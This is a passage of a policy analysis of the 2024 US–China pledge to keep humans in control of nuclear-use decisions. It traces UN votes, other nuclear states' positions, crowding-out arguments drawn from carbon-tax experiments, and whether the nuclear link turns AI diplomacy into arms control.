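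The 2024 statement more plausibly led to the Shenzhen understanding. China was slow to agree in 2024, so without the Lima statement Xi would have been less likely to accept a promise about military decisions in general during a single meeting in 2026. He had already promised, beside an American president, that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and nothing bad had come of it. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the Lima meeting also mentioned responsible military AI, which was another precedent for the 2026 understanding.

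The pledge could have contributed to the 2026 talks by making them politically acceptable or by supplying shared wording. The evidence would be much stronger if the two governments put their understanding in writing, in Miami or later, and used Lima's phrase "human control" instead of Bessent's "involved". A Chinese official's account of why Xi agreed would be stronger still. For now, the strongest sign of the pledge's influence on the talks is an unwritten promise on a related subject, which only the American side has described.

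## Have other nuclear-armed states and international forums followed?

Six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states have now said in some form that humans should decide on nuclear use, up from three in 2022. Britain, France and the United States were the first three. Pakistan endorsed the principle at a summit in Seoul in September 2024, China accepted it in Lima two months later, and India stated it at the United Nations in 2025. Russia, North Korea and Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, have made no such pledge. When other governments tried to make nuclear powers explain the pledge and put it into practice, none of the nine supported them.

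### The sentence Washington removed

On 16 February 2023 the State Department published a draft *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which set out non-binding principles on topics such as legal reviews and oversight by senior officials. The draft contained the same sentence on human control of nuclear weapons that the three allies had used in 2022. The United States had removed the sentence by the time it opened the declaration to other states that November. Su and colleagues trace the change to consultations with American allies, which suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion".

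This official explanation omits who objected and why. The objections apparently came from friendly governments, so rivalry with China or Russia can't be the whole reason. Some governments that want to abolish nuclear weapons may have been reluctant to endorse a sentence about how to use them responsibly. The US government judged that a declaration on military AI would do better without the nuclear pledge. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration.

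### Seoul and A Coruña

The second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that brings governments together with companies and researchers, was held in Seoul on 9–10 September 2024. Its *Blueprint for Action* repeated the pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, using the allies' 2022 wording, which is broader than that of the Lima statement. More than 60 countries endorsed the blueprint, including France, Pakistan, Britain and the United States. China attended but did not endorse it.

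A broad document with the nuclear sentence attracted about as many states as one without it. This weakens the idea that the sentence necessarily reduces support, though the documents differ in other ways. South Korea hosted the summit, and some governments may find it easier to endorse the result of an international meeting than an American text. The blueprint also included a statement that human control is needed, but did not require any particular state to promise it.

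Support for the summits then fell. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, signed its declaration. The United States, which had endorsed the Seoul blueprint 17 months earlier, did not sign. Neither did China, which had accepted human control of nuclear use at Lima in the meantime but still would not join a wider declaration on military AI.

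### The UN resolution of 2025

Mexico then took the subject to the United Nations, starting consultations in July 2025 on a resolution about AI in NC3. It told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the text would create no new body and cost nothing. The final version, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), took note of the Lima statement and of the French and British pledge, and urged other states to make similar declarations.

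The resolution went further than the pledges it cited in three ways:

- It demanded human control and oversight of NC3 systems as a whole.
- It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put human control into practice, and to inform other governments voluntarily about how they were doing so.
- It called for "common understandings" and confidence-building measures in disarmament forums and at meetings of treaty parties.

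If shared wording can widen cooperation, this was a good opportunity, because Mexico started from phrases that four nuclear powers had already accepted and asked them to take a modest next step.

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. France, Britain and the United States, the first governments to pledge human control, voted with Russia and North Korea against a resolution that demanded it.

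The other three nuclear-armed states, India, China and Pakistan, abstained. India announced its abstention. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), an analysis from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that all nuclear weapons states either abstained on the resolution or opposed it. China and Pakistan are not among the nine opponents, so they must have abstained.

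Opponents also objected to individual paragraphs. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists the United States, Britain, France and Russia as the states that requested votes on them. In one of these votes, eight states opposed putting the subject on the Assembly's 2026 agenda, and 44 abstained.

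### Why the allies voted no

France spoke for all three allies after the committee vote on 31 October. In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), the three object that the resolution does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, then repeat their commitment to human control in the full 2022 wording.

The objection has some basis. The resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as better verification, and does not mention that AI could make warning systems more reliable. Japan shared the concern and abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Australia also wanted more on the opportunities but voted in favor because it thought the resolution would send an important signal about human control. The lack of balance therefore did not require a vote against.

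The resolution's demands may have mattered more. Britain, France and the United States had already published the principle of human control but had not explained how they apply it to warning systems or decision support. Voting for the resolution would have made it harder for them to refuse to explain this later. The resolution also describes nuclear disarmament as the only absolute guarantee against nuclear use, and the allies opposed several other resolutions that day partly because of their language on disarmament.

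The joint explanation also shows that the Trump administration has reaffirmed the Biden-era pledge. It dates from nine months into Trump's second term and commits "our three countries" to human control over actions that inform a nuclear decision, as well as those that carry it out. In the resolution, by contrast, the Assembly attributed the broad 2022 wording only to France and Britain and mentioned the United States only in connection with Lima.

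China's abstention suggests that it did not want to go beyond the Lima statement, and is consistent with China having deliberately accepted the narrower wording in 2024.

### India and Pakistan

India gave the clearest statement of any state that did not support the resolution. Its delegate told the committee on 3 November that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), a machine-generated record. He added that AI in NC3 was a complex subject on which states lacked common concepts. He also said that the technology could improve these systems and that nobody should stigmatize it as a whole.

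That statement meets the definition of a nuclear human-control pledge, although India made it while explaining why it would not support a resolution on the same subject. India voted for the wider UN resolution on military AI. In its written explanation of that vote, it objected only to passages that applied human rights law to armed conflict (India, 2025).

Pakistan has gone further in public. It endorsed the Seoul blueprint, and in September 2025 its defense minister, Khawaja Asif, told the Security Council that AI applications "without meaningful human control, should be prohibited", as Dawn reported. Speaking four months after a brief war with India, he complained that one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another. Pakistan therefore has a reason to want limits on military AI that is unrelated to any pledge by Washington or Beijing. Its abstention on Mexico's resolution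 shows that even a government that wants binding limits on AI weapons may not want other states to scrutinize its nuclear command systems.

Neither India nor Pakistan seems to have been following the Lima statement. Pakistan endorsed the principle of human control two months before Lima. India addressed the issue a year after Lima, in response to Mexico's resolution, and may only have been describing its existing practice. The two have not made a joint pledge, although a missile fired by one could reach the other within minutes, leaving little time to correct a false warning.

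### Russia's objections and the five-power talks

Russia is the most important state that has not made the pledge. In a speech on 30 October explaining its vote against Mexico's resolution (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025), it called the initiative "clearly premature" and argued that any commitments would be speculative until states agreed on what AI and human control meant. It also thought it "counterproductive" to separate AI in nuclear forces from the wider balance between nuclear powers, and wanted nuclear-armed states to lead the discussion.

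Russia's point about definitions has merit. Su and colleagues also find that states have not clearly defined human control, but they conclude that governments should define it, while Russia treated the gap as a reason to wait. Russia could have done what India did and stated that humans would make the launch decision while declining to support the resolution. It may have refused to make even this narrow statement because it wants to keep the subject as a bargaining chip for talks on missiles and missile defense, or simply because it does not want to adopt a formula that three NATO members proposed.

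Russia's preferred forum is the group of five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The five, also the permanent members of the Security Council, have met since 2009. They agreed on a joint statement about nuclear war in January 2022, but Russia has not joined the other four in promising to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

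The five have not made much progress on how to apply the principle either. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, written in September, Kimball (2026) found that nuclear-weapon states had failed to hold sustained discussions on how each would implement and enforce human control. He also judged that the Trump administration had not engaged constructively with China or Russia on nuclear weapons since New START expired in February.

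The tone of the 2025 committee session helps to explain this. When the three Western powers repeated their pledge, they also accused China of an opaque build-up and Russia of dangerous nuclear rhetoric in support of a war of aggression, without naming either country. A few days later, the American delegate named both as the obstacle to disarmament. Agreeing that humans should decide on nuclear use did little to improve relations among governments that disagreed about almost everything else in nuclear policy.

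The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in New York in the spring of 2026 was another natural place to develop the pledge. The three allies had launched it at the previous conference, in 2022, and the Assembly had asked treaty meetings to work on common understandings of human control. But these conferences work by consensus, so Russia can block a final document. In September, Kimball wrote that there were still "no agreed definitions, rules of the road, or accountability mechanisms".

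### Do states that make the pledge accept wider commitments?

On the day it adopted the nuclear resolution, the Assembly also adopted a broader one on military AI, which set up informal exchanges in Geneva on the technology's opportunities and risks. The broader resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, while the nuclear resolution received 118 votes in favor.

The gap suggests that nuclear weapons can be a harder subject for international agreement on AI than military AI in general. Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan raised no objection to the broader resolution but did not support the nuclear one. However, Mexico's nuclear resolution was also stronger. It made a demand and asked governments to publish their policies, while the broader one mostly invited them to talk, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the subject.

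The United States opposed both resolutions. It had supported the broader resolution's predecessor in 2024, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). This time its delegation warned of a "global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under centralized control. In the same session, the United States reaffirmed the nuclear pledge but withdrew its support for wider talks on military AI.

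US resistance continued in 2026. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that in November opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia watered down an agreement on autonomous weapons and left open whether future rules would be binding. Four days later, a UN committee approved a draft on non-military AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that both the United States and the European Union objected. Even France, a founding supporter of the nuclear pledge, belongs to a bloc that resisted giving the UN this role in civilian AI.

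The table compares the nine nuclear-armed states. "No objection" means that a state neither opposed the broader resolution nor abstained.

| State | Human-control pledge | UN resolution on AI in NC3, 2025 | UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | Seoul blueprint, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022; Lima, 2024; repeated 2025 | Against | Against | Endorsed |
| Britain | 2022; repeated 2025 | Against | No objection | Endorsed |
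| France | 2022; repeated 2025 | Against | No objection | Endorsed |
| China | Lima, 2024 | Abstained | No objection | Not endorsed |
| India | Stated in 2025 | Abstained | In favor | Not endorsed |
| Pakistan | Through the Seoul blueprint | Abstained | No objection | Endorsed |
| Russia | None | Against | Against | Not endorsed |
| Israel | None | Against | Against | Not endorsed |
| North Korea | None | Against | Against | Not endorsed |

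At first sight, the table supports the gateway argument. Five of the six states with a pledge raised no objection to the broader resolution, and all three states without one opposed it. If the five had been picked at random from the nine states, the chance that all of them had made a pledge would be 1 in 21.

But the gateway argument is about what happens after a state makes the pledge, so changes over time are more informative. The committee voted on the earlier version of the broader resolution in November 2024, shortly before Lima. Only Russia and North Korea opposed it, and none of the six abstentions listed by the United Nations came from a nuclear-armed state. China and India therefore had no objection before they made their pledges, and their position was the same a year later.

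Only the United States and Israel changed position between the two votes, both toward opposition. Of the two, only the United States had made the pledge, so the pledge cannot explain the shift. The change of government in Washington is a better explanation, since Israel often votes with the United States. The most likely reason for the pattern in the table is that governments more open to international rules on military AI are also more willing to promise human control of nuclear weapons.

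The pledge has encouraged similar statements. Mexico used the Lima statement to ask other nuclear powers to make their own, and India made one while explaining its abstention. But in the votes and declarations since 2022, no nuclear-armed state has clearly become more willing to accept wider AI commitments after making the pledge, and the United States has become less willing.

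## Does the pledge use up the political will for harder agreements?

Some critics think the world would be better off without the pledge because a small measure can reduce support or effort for a larger one, an effect economists call crowding out.

The argument that the pledge uses up political will combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that leaders seldom meet and have few negotiators working on AI, so effort they spend on a one-sentence pledge is not available for anything else. The second is that leaders who have signed the pledge can answer any question about AI and nuclear weapons by pointing to it. The third is that the public will relax when it hears that humans will stay in control, and will stop pressing for more.

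### Time and effort

In 2024, one American official, Tarun Chhabra, both led the delegation to Geneva and publicly urged China to accept human control of nuclear weapons. Work on the pledge left him less time to arrange a second round of talks.

The pledge was one sentence and needed no test methods or technical annexes. More staff time would not have settled the dispute over export controls that hindered the Geneva talks. Work on the pledge also ended in November 2024, long before the 2026 talks.

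### False reassurance

The claim that leaders use the pledge as an excuse has better support. The war-gaming researcher Jacquelyn Schneider fears that officials could stumble into a nuclear conflict because a flawed AI system predicts that it is unavoidable. She has heard senior commanders ask for a tool that would use war-game results to give them the solution in a real crisis. Futurism reports her fears alongside a senior official's reply to such concerns: "The administration supports the need to maintain human control over nuclear weapons." A president could follow that policy and still act on the bad advice that worries Schneider.

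Three weeks after the Lima pledge, Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, warned that such commitments create "a false sense of security". Operators may trust a machine too much, or distrust it when they need to act fast, and keeping a human in the loop prevents neither problem. In 2003 the American Patriot air-defense system shot down several friendly aircraft even though it had human operators in the loop (Chatham House, *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, 2025). Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue that decision-support systems can sideline people who still have formal authority, because those people are short of time and cannot see how the system reached its answer. Nuclear early warning is one of their two main examples.

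Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, finds the Lima statement encouraging in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* but thinks it "overshadows" a harder problem. He worries most about systems outside the nuclear chain of command. Analysts might use one model to pick out objects in surveillance images and another to summarize a crisis, and errors in both could affect what the president is told. The president's advisers might not know that analysts had used AI. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

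These writers show that the pledge is inadequate, but none of them identifies a better safeguard that a government abandoned because it had made the pledge. Shanahan calls the Lima statement an important beginning, and Saltini and Pan want Washington and Beijing to build on it. Four days before the statement, the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) argued that existing initiatives did not deal adequately with decision support, so the gap predates the pledge.

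The closest thing to an example of a pledge displacing harder agreements is the 2025 UN vote, when the three Western allies repeated their pledge but opposed Mexico's resolution. The pledge gave them something reassuring to say, but they probably had other reasons for their votes, since Russia, which had made no pledge, also voted against the resolution.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how little the nuclear pledge restrains a government on other uses of AI. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Trump administration pressed the company to remove human-in-the-loop requirements that kept its model out of fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labeled it a supply chain risk and ordered its model removed from military systems. The administration supports human control of nuclear weapons but saw human control of these other weapons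 as a delay.

### Measurable standards

Saltini and Pan would supplement the promise of human control with a numerical limit on risk. They take the idea from civilian nuclear power. American regulators at first required particular safety features, such as backup systems, without calculating how likely an accident was. A 1975 study showed how to estimate the odds, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led regulators to use such methods more widely. By 1986 their benchmark was that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation.

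For nuclear weapons, Saltini and Pan suggest keeping the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million per year. Engineers would draw an event tree, which starts with a failure and follows each safeguard that might stop it. Suppose an AI system reports a false attack once every ten years. Backup sensors fail to correct it 1 time in 100, officers then fail to catch the error 1 time in 100, and a leader who receives the false report orders a launch 1 time in 100. The annual risk is

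0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001, or 1 in 10 million.

Now suppose the officers come to trust the system and miss 1 error in 10. The risk rises to 1 in a million, ten times the limit. The numbers are invented, but the government keeps its pledge in both cases because a human decides whether to launch.

This approach needs numbers that nobody knows. Saltini and Pan concede that these methods handle human and organizational failings poorly, which include the officers' errors. The calculation also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but one cyberattack might deceive both the AI system and the backup sensors. A rival government could not check the result. Saltini and Pan accept that states may be unable to measure the risk with confidence, but think that learning this would be useful in itself.

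Kimball prefers measures that don't require such estimates. He wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, allow independent audits, and discuss automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading toward nuclear escalation. His list starts with a formal commitment to human control, so he too treats the pledge as a base for stronger measures.

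### The carbon-tax experiments

The best evidence that an easy measure can weaken support for a harder one comes from climate policy. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) ran six experiments on support for a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The easier alternative was a nudge, a policy that steers people's choices without forbidding any. Electricity companies would enroll customers in a green energy plan unless they opted out.

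In the first experiment, 201 people recruited online imagined they were policymakers. Some could either adopt the tax or do nothing, and 70 percent of them chose the tax. Others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and only 55 percent of them chose the tax, with or without the nudge. Later experiments varied the order of the questions, the description of the tax and the policy area.

| Policy and respondents | Number | Support without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it | Significant at 5% level? |
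|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, online | 201 | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| Carbon tax, mild description | 401 | 72% | 63% | No |
| Carbon tax, painful description | 399 | 46% | 38% | No |
| Carbon tax, green energy nudge | 402 | 45% | 26% | Yes |
| Carbon tax, retirement savings nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% | No |
| Carbon tax, nudge question first | 409 | 61% | 43% | Yes |
| Higher social security tax, nudge question first | 401 | 59% | 41% | Yes |
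| Carbon tax, public policy graduates | 321 | 76% | 59% | Yes |
| Higher social security tax, public policy graduates | 320 | 64% | 54% | No |

Several of the individual results are weak, but almost all point the same way. Across the environmental experiments, the average effect was fairly small, at 0.30 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.37). The result for public policy graduates is particularly relevant to diplomacy because more than half of them had held jobs connected with policymaking. Asking about the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge, so the effect ran in only one direction.

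The three researchers think the nudge gave people false hope that they could solve the problem without much cost. Their last experiment tested two ways to correct this. Support for the tax was 70 percent among people who considered it first and 60 percent among those who considered the nudge first. When the researchers told people that the nudge would reduce total emissions only slightly, support rose to 72 percent. Telling them that the revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes raised it to 73 percent. Neither message noticeably reduced support for the nudge.

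These results apply only partly to the pledge. Like the nudge, it is an easy measure that seems to address a frightening problem. But the respondents answered hypothetical questions in a few minutes, while governments decide over months and know far more about their options. Voters also do not choose between a nuclear pledge and a treaty on frontier AI, and the public in China has little say in either.

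The retirement savings result also suggests that the pledge might crowd out some agreements more than others. A nudge for retirement savings did not affect support for a carbon tax, because it addressed a different problem. By the same logic, a pledge about nuclear launch should reduce support for limits on AI in missile warning more than support for safety tests of civilian models. It could reduce support for both if people think of "AI risk" as a single problem that the two presidents have dealt with.

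In the experiments, telling people that the easy measure was only a small step removed the effect, but this is harder in diplomacy. An American official who tells voters that the pledge is only a beginning, as Sullivan did in Lima, also gives Beijing a reason to refuse it.

The public does not seem to have become less worried since the Lima pledge, though this is hard to measure without surveys about it. Diaz-Maurin (2026) reports in *AI for peace* that Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders meeting at the Vatican in July 2026 warned that AI was eroding human control over existential decisions and urged the public to mobilize. They were already worried, so their warning is weak evidence of what everyone else thinks. The partial test ban reduced public pressure by removing fallout from the air, but the pledge changed nothing that people could notice.

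### Why easy promises are easy to keep

If nobody broke the pledge, that record would mean little, for reasons that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) explain in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They were responding to scholars who had found that states usually comply with treaties even without enforcement, and who concluded that future agreements could also do without it.

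They object that states choose which treaties to sign and rarely negotiate ones they expect to break. They imagine a school official who counts the mistakes at concerts after her district has cut rehearsals. She finds few and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

Downs and his colleagues therefore distinguish compliance from depth, which is how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100 percent agree to reduce them. Bigger cuts benefit both countries, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit. A threat to retaliate for two periods can support a cut of 5 percent. Even a threat to retaliate forever supports a cut of only about 37 percent.

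The examples that Downs and colleagues give fit this pattern. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union mostly froze missile launchers at existing levels. The second would have let the number of weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. By contrast, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s imposed ambitious limits on warships and had more compliance problems than any other arms agreement. One Japanese cruiser was 20 percent larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers exceeded their limit. The treaties that ended the Cold War required large changes with little enforcement, but Downs and colleagues doubt that they are real exceptions, because the Soviet system that would have resisted them was disappearing.

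The human-control pledge requires almost no change in what governments would do anyway, so they have no reason to cheat and need no threat of punishment to keep them honest. An agreement to delay a powerful AI model would give both sides a strong reason to cheat. The United States and China made a more demanding promise than the pledge in the mid-2010s, when they agreed to stop hacking each other. In *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), a set of comments by fellows of the Center for European Policy Analysis, Rostoum judges that if that deal ever had any teeth, they are "pretty much gone".

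The argument also weakens the crowding-out claim. If states sign shallow agreements because they can't enforce deep ones, there was no deep agreement for the shallow one to replace. Lin (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons*, thinks international limits on AI in nuclear forces are unlikely because verifying them would be daunting even with highly intrusive inspections. If he is right, the alternative to the Lima statement was probably no statement.

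### What governments gave up in 2024 and 2025

The most obvious thing the pledge could have displaced is a second round of the Geneva talks. Six months had already passed without one when Biden and Xi made the pledge in Lima, so the pledge cannot explain that delay. Without the pledge, Biden might have set a date for new talks before he left office, but the next administration could have ignored it.

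The losses in 2025 were greater, and the United States caused most of them. In February the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris, while France, China and India signed it, according to OODA Loop's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Vice President JD Vance criticized excessive regulation in his speech there, and the British government said only that it could not agree to every part of the text. Later that year the United States reversed its position on the UN resolution on military AI, which Klare links to Trump's aim of winning a race for "global dominance" in AI.

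The change of administration explains the shift in American policy on wider agreements much better than the pledge does. After the United States first made the pledge in 2022, the Biden administration continued to support wider agreements, launching its declaration on military AI in 2023 and endorsing the Seoul blueprint in 2024. American policy changed within weeks of Trump taking office. China's pledge did not stop it from endorsing broader principles either, as it signed the Paris declaration three months after making the pledge in Lima.

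Other obstacles also had little to do with the pledge. Su and colleagues report that talks among the five recognized nuclear powers stalled after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Waldersee (2026) reports in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that the United States and China both declined to sign the military AI declaration in A Coruña, and that delegates blamed tensions between Washington and its European allies for some countries' reluctance.

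Political will can also recover quickly, as it did in 2026 after the Mythos announcement. Kevin Allison, another contributor to the comments that Lewis and colleagues published before the September summit, still expected at best a working group, a hotline or a framework for more talks, because the two governments define risk differently. He did not suggest that they thought the Lima statement had already solved the problem.

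A pledge could most plausibly use up the political will for safeguards that each country could adopt alone, since these don't require trusting or inspecting a rival. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called on every nuclear-armed state to review how AI affects its protections against mistaken or unauthorized use. A government has less reason to start such a review if it believes its promise of human control has settled the matter.

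## Does the nuclear link turn AI talks into arms control?

Even if the pledge doesn't use up political will, it could affect who runs later AI talks and what the two sides demand. If governments approach AI as a nuclear weapons issue, they may put defense officials in charge of the talks, and these officials keep secrets and judge success against a rival. The disputes that have blocked US–China nuclear talks for years may also carry over. AI talks would then turn into arms control, in which rivals bargain over limits on their forces and each fears conceding more than the other.

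Events since Lima do not support either worry very well, though both are reasonable. AI became a security matter mainly through chip controls and its use in war, and the concessions China seeks in AI talks concern chips rather than warheads.

### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde use the term "securitization" for how leaders take an issue out of ordinary politics by presenting it as a threat to survival. They focus less on whether the threat is real than on who declares it, whose survival is supposedly at stake, and whether an audience accepts the claim. Securitization succeeds only with that acceptance, which lets leaders do things people would normally resist, such as deciding in secret or overriding rules.

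The three scholars place public issues on a scale. At one end the state ignores an issue, in the middle the state debates the issue and budgets for it, as it does for schools, and at the other end the state treats it as an emergency. The scholars generally see emergency treatment as a failure of normal politics and prefer to move issues back to the middle, though they accept that such treatment is sometimes unavoidable.

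A nuclear pledge could push governments toward treating AI as an emergency. Suppose Washington and Beijing tried to build on the Lima statement by discussing AI in missile warning. Only people with security clearances could prepare the American position, so the government would send defense and intelligence officials. They could not describe their own warning systems without revealing weaknesses, so they would share little. They would also tend to judge a proposal by whether the rival gained more, even when it made both countries safer. The scientists and companies who know most about how frontier models fail would hear about the talks afterwards. If the same officials then took over talks on civilian models, they could bring these habits to a routine exchange about testing.

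Unofficial US–China talks on AI already lean toward arms control. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) cites a spring 2024 count of eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues since 2022, only two of which dealt specifically with the safety and governance of frontier AI. Most of the dialogues drew their participants from foreign policy or the military, with too few from industry or technical fields. The count predates the Lima pledge, so the pledge did not cause this imbalance.

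Camp and Bachman work at Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers parts of American nuclear weapons. Their first option for the Trump administration is an official dialogue on military uses of AI, building on the Lima statement. Critics fear this path. But Camp and Bachman also want more scientists in the unofficial talks and suggest the American national laboratories as hosts, so people who work on nuclear weapons do not always want to keep technical experts out.

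A September 2026 proposal shows how ideas that start with nuclear weapons can spread to civilian life. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes recommendations by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who both took part in a long-running dialogue on AI and national security. Jiang wants explicit red lines to stop AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and health care. Under this plan, security experts would set the rules for hospitals, though few people would object to protecting hospitals from autonomous attack.

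### Who handles AI in each government

AI is already a formal responsibility of the Chinese foreign ministry's Department of Arms Control, which also handles nuclear weapons, nonproliferation and missiles, AsiaOne reports. The ministry's page for the department lists export control among its functions. The department's head, Sun Xiaobo, is also the ministry's Coordinator for AI Affairs.

Sun's two jobs had him speaking on both arms control and AI in 2026. In the spring he spoke for China at the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in October he led its delegation to the UN disarmament committee. Between the two, he addressed a meeting in Xi'an attended by the UN's deputy secretary-general (Sun 2026, *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*).

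The department's list of AI documents suggests that this is weaker evidence of securitization than it looks. The list, *Artificial Intelligence Issues* from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has seven entries, and only one is specifically about military AI. The others include a 2022 paper on ethics, a plan for helping developing countries build AI capacity, and an initiative on international cooperation. Chinese arms control diplomats therefore also handle civilian AI. They may bring the habits of arms control to it, or they may just be the diplomats who know how to negotiate about technology, but we can't tell which from a list of titles.

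The United States has no equivalent office. AsiaOne reports that the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon are among the bodies that share responsibility for national security policy on AI. This makes it hard to match delegations. An American who wants to discuss model testing could face a Chinese diplomat whose last negotiation was about missiles, and a Chinese arms control official might face a delegation led by someone from the Treasury.

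The Department of Arms Control has not led China's side in the official talks, however. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led it at Geneva, and the 2026 talks ran through the trade channel. If the pledge had drawn AI into military diplomacy, we would expect defense or arms control officials to be in charge two years later.

Technical experts seem to have had little part in the September session, as critics feared, but that was because the two governments discussed AI during a round of trade talks. This suggests that economic officials can leave scientists out as easily as generals can.

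### AI was a security matter before Lima

In October 2022, the United States began restricting China's access to the most advanced AI chips, citing national security. By the time of the joint statement in Lima two years later, Chinese officials were making a complaint much like the one in the 1998 book. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024), Lin said that Washington "overstretches the concept of national security, politicizes trade and tech issues".

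American officials have since applied the same logic to AI models. On 12 June 2026, according to Brookings, the government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models, three days after the company released Fable to the public. Anthropic withdrew Fable altogether. The government later lifted the controls on Fable but continued to limit the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. Officials overrode the normal rules of commerce, which is close to what the three scholars mean by securitization, and they did so without relying on the nuclear pledge.

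China has also treated AI as a security matter. The State Council Information Office's 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, groups AI with outer space and cyberspace as new fields of security. In *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, Mokry (2025) compares it with the two earlier arms control white papers, from 1995 and 2005, and finds that the chapter on these fields is new. AsiaOne reports that in September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle", citing AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran. Such strikes give a minister reason to see AI as a military technology even without a nuclear pledge.

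The white paper also gives some indication of how Beijing regards the pledge. In it, the State Council Information Office lists China's confidence-building measures, such as notifying other countries of missile launches, and mentions the 1998 declaration by China and the United States that they would not target their nuclear weapons at each other. It leaves out the Lima statement, made a year before the paper. If Chinese officials saw the pledge as the start of arms control for AI, they had an obvious chance here to claim credit for it. They may have omitted it because Xi made it with Biden, or because they thought it too small to mention. The paper's section on military AI does include a broader principle, that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control".

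The pledge might have slightly reduced the more harmful kind of securitization. Under the chip controls, each country sees the other as the danger, while the Lima statement is about a danger to both, that a machine could make the launch decision. Officials can treat that danger as a matter of survival without treating each other as the enemy. But any such effect must have been small, because Washington kept tightening its chip controls.

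### What China asks for in nuclear talks

Issue linkage means making progress on one subject depend on concessions in another. It can help or hurt, as three possible agreements with invented payoffs illustrate.

| Agreement | Gain to the United States | Gain to China |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of methods for testing AI models | +1 | +1 |
| Limits on the most powerful models | +3 | −1 |
| Easier Chinese access to AI chips | −2 | +4 |

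Both governments would accept the exchange of testing methods on its own. If China refused to discuss testing without chips, Washington would reject the package because it would leave the United States 1 point worse off, and both would lose an agreement they wanted. By contrast, China would refuse limits on powerful models on their own, but if Washington offered chips in return, the United States would gain 1 point overall and China 3.

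Linking issues in a negotiation threatens modest cooperation that both sides already want, but it may be the only way to reach a deeper agreement that would, on its own, leave one side worse off. The human-control pledge is an example of modest cooperation. Critics fear that, because the pledge concerns nuclear weapons, it gives China an opening to attach its nuclear demands to AI talks that would otherwise be easy.

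China has two long-standing demands, and Sun (2024), in *Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control*, put both to the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 2024:

- The five recognized nuclear powers should agree on no first use, a promise never to use nuclear weapons unless an enemy has used them first.
- The United States and Russia should make deep, binding cuts to their arsenals before other nuclear powers join disarmament talks.

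He also told Washington to withdraw its nuclear weapons from other countries and to stop deploying land-based intermediate-range missiles in the Asia-Pacific. The State Council Information Office repeats both demands in the white paper. China has long wanted a no-first-use treaty, and the Office dates China's first draft to January 1994.

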